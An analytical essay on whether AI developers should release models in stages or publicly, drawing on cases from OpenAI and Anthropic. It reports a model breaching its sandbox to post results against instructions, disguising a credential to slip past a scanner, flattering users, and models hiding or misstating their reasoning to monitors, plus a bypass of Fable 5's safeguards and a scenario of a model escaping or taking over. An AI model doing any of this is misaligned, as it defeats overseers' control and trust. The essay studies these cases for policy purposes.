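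OpenAI later attributed this caution to its old belief that AI would advance in one leap. Miles Brundage, who had taken part in the decision, replied that none of it depended on that belief. He said OpenAI had shared what it learned at each step, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He was more worried that OpenAI's new account implied that people need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they hold a model back, which he called a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

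Whether OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was a mistake depends on what it could have known in 2019. Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm and would let the developer discover and avoid permanent damage of 50 units. Delay is then worthwhile whenever the chance of damage is above 2%. If the chance is 5%, delay is clearly right, but 19 times out of 20 there would have been no damage and the developer would look foolish afterwards. A developer that was too cautious would also raise many false alarms, so GPT-2 alone can't show whether OpenAI was too cautious.

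Mowshowitz defends the 2019 decision by arguing that OpenAI was testing a theory about harm while it could still turn the model off. This is only partly right. OpenAI could still decide not to release larger versions, but nobody could recall the smaller ones once it had published them.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. Staged release partly addresses this concern, because a developer can expand access slowly even after a large jump in capability.

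### What OpenAI learned from its own staff

The model that OpenAI described in July 2026 is the best evidence that a developer can learn without a public release. OpenAI had built it to work alone for very long periods, and a limited group of staff used it under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and went back to the user, but this one often looked for a way around it.

In one case, OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, but the contest's rules called for submitting work publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, then made the submission. In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access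 credential in its code. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access. Its staff turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. They also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps could look unacceptable even if each step looked fine. When they replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the several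 weeks before it published its account.

The failure, the repair and the second trial all happened before the public could use the model. OpenAI cites the episode in support of iterative deployment, but it equally supports critics who say that deployment needn't be public. It isn't conclusive for either side, because OpenAI built its safeguards from the same kinds of failure it then replayed, which makes the replay weak evidence about new kinds, and because a few weeks is a short trial.

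Some of the effects were also permanent. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen the training method and used it, and a series of later records cite it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 set one of those records after finding the submission while the company Prime Intellect was testing the model on the same contest. Publishing a better way to train a small model hurt nobody, but if the model had published a way of breaking into banks, closing the submission would also have been too late to keep others from using it.

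### Hosted models that went wrong or stayed restricted

A fault in an update to GPT-4o got past every early stage. OpenAI began sending the update to ChatGPT's users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

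OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The automated tests looked good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, OpenAI launched it because the small number of users who tried it had liked it.

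Testers had noticed something during limited use, and OpenAI overrode their warning, which weakens the defence that only wide release exposed the fault. A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have missed it too, since people tend to like flattery. OpenAI has said it will let testers' judgements block a launch, and it proposed an extra testing stage for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. OpenAI also learned how far people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which a small trial would have been less likely to reveal. The rollback could not undo decisions people had already made on the faulty version's advice.

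Anthropic took the opposite course with Claude Mythos Preview and released it only to selected partners. In the system card, its published account of the model's testing, Anthropic says early signs in training were worrying enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. They found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so the company gave it to about 50 partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by June these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and about 150 more organisations were about to join.

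That is a lot to learn from access that Anthropic could end at any time. The programmer Simon Willison also quotes Anthropic's plan to launch safeguards first with a less dangerous model from its Opus line and improve them there, without exposing the public to the model that most needed them. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily. Its own safety policy did not require the restriction, and another company with a similar model might have sold it to everyone.

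Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 because of export controls, not to reverse a faulty update, though the withdrawal is sometimes mentioned alongside these cases as a rollback. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with heavy safeguards for general use, and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that evening.

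The US government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow bypass. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

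Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. By the time access returned on 1 July, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

Anthropic was able to withdraw a very widely used model within hours, which no publisher of open weights could have done. But if its tests were right, attackers lost only abilities they could find elsewhere, while customers lost the model for 19 days. Withdrawal becomes more disruptive as more customers depend on a model, so it is easiest in the early stages of a release.

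Public release did correct one mistake that private testing had not. Anthropic had designed the model to give less effective help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. Two days after launch, following an outcry, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, according to Willison (2026). But critics could read about the policy in the system card, so publishing that document before launch might have drawn the same objections.

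### Irremediable harm as a test

A developer who releases in stages needs some way to decide which harms justify going no further. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a test that comes close to distinguishing temporary harms from lasting ones. The company tracks a capability if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel the harm at once or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The tracked areas include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "high" level in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the "critical" level, it also needs them during development.

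The framework therefore treats irreversibility as a reason for special care, as critics of iterative deployment want. However, its test applies to the disaster at the end of a chain of events, not to smaller permanent changes that make the disaster more likely. A rise in break-ins that exhausts a country's security staff might never cross the threshold, because the victims can repair the damage from each one. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, even if the model is below the "high" level. The threshold is high for a practical reason. Almost every release has some small permanent effect, and a company that tracked them all would have no way to set priorities.

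Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview comes closer, with a threat model that almost exactly describes a risk-raising harm. It concerns AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could take actions leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models. The threat model covers only what an AI system might do, such as sabotaging safety research. It leaves out a release's effects on rivals, criminals and governments, where critics think much of the permanent damage occurs.

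### Lessons that need the public

A developer can learn a lot from limited release, but society learns much less. A school can't learn from a trial at a software company how homework changes when every pupil has a chatbot. Some harms, such as fake recordings reducing trust in genuine ones, depend on large numbers of people. Limited release also leaves out many defenders. While Mythos Preview was available to about 50 partners, a volunteer who maintained a small but important piece of software usually had to wait for one of them to find its flaws.

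Public access to a hosted model could avoid most of these losses. Some safety researchers do need open weights, but much of their work doesn't require the newest model. A developer could publish the weights after the hosted version, once defenders have had time to prepare, and lose little of what it would learn from researchers.

Releasing a hosted model to the public would still have lasting effects on criminals and competitors. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful abilities before developers have dealt with them, and he called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". That charge is hard to sustain when a model has already been through internal use and a partner trial without serious trouble. It is stronger when a developer skips those stages or overrides their findings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

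### Models that never leave the company

By late 2026 some people at the leading companies were asking whether to stop permanently at the first stage. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released. The models had become difficult to contain in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

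Companies that kept their best models private could still share what those models produce, an option OpenAI mentioned in its 2025 statement on safety. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can study the proof without having the model.

OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the proposal by saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the first point, since an unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for it. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost to itself, and had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would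 put profit ahead of safety, and outsiders have less chance to object if they never see the model.

An essay from the summer of 2026, *Beware delaying public deployment*, argues that holding back only the public release could make catastrophe more likely. A company that finishes a powerful model first uses it internally, where it may help design its successor. If the first model has goals its makers didn't intend, or secretly serves a few people, it can build the same goals or loyalty into the next. By the time a successor is strong enough to take over, a check before public release will probably fail. The successor may appear safe in tests, win the political argument over its release, or escape. It would also be so useful that competing companies and countries would press for its release. The essay concludes that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development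 and internal use.

The essay also argues that if the models inside companies are many months ahead of the ones people can use, voters and officials will be making decisions with older models in mind, while a few insiders gain an advantage over everyone else. On this view, access for selected partners provides few of the benefits of full release, because public awareness comes from widespread use. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, the essay even recommends public release before the company uses them for that research.

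It concedes that delay probably reduces catastrophic misuse in the near term, and that attackers may have a bigger advantage in biology than in computing. It adds that the biggest drawback of public release may be that rivals use the model in their own research or train on its answers, which speeds up the race and shrinks the leader's margin. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh these drawbacks, but is far from confident.

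The essay is persuasive about harms that begin inside a company, because delaying public release does not stop a flawed model from shaping its successor. It is much less persuasive about harms that begin with the public, such as criminals learning to break into networks, because delay gives defenders time. The first kind of harm calls for a check before internal use, and the second for a check before each wider release. Laws have concentrated on checks before wider release. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model to the public, though it also requires them to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

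Outsiders can learn about a model without everyone having access to it. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, calls for internationally coordinated independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. It says that a technology that can find thousands of flaws in systems everyone depends on should not be controlled only by its creators' internal judgement. Audits would help legislators more than schools or hospitals, which need practice with the technology itself.

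Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offers some of that practice. The public could use a frontier model's general abilities, while only a small vetted group could use its strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company expanded this to three tiers of access in October, with security professionals applying for the tier that suits their work. This narrows the gap between what insiders and the public can use, and Anthropic can still cut off either group. But the arrangement depends on safeguards that Anthropic says are probably impossible to make fully robust, and a criminal who gets past them keeps whatever the model has already revealed.
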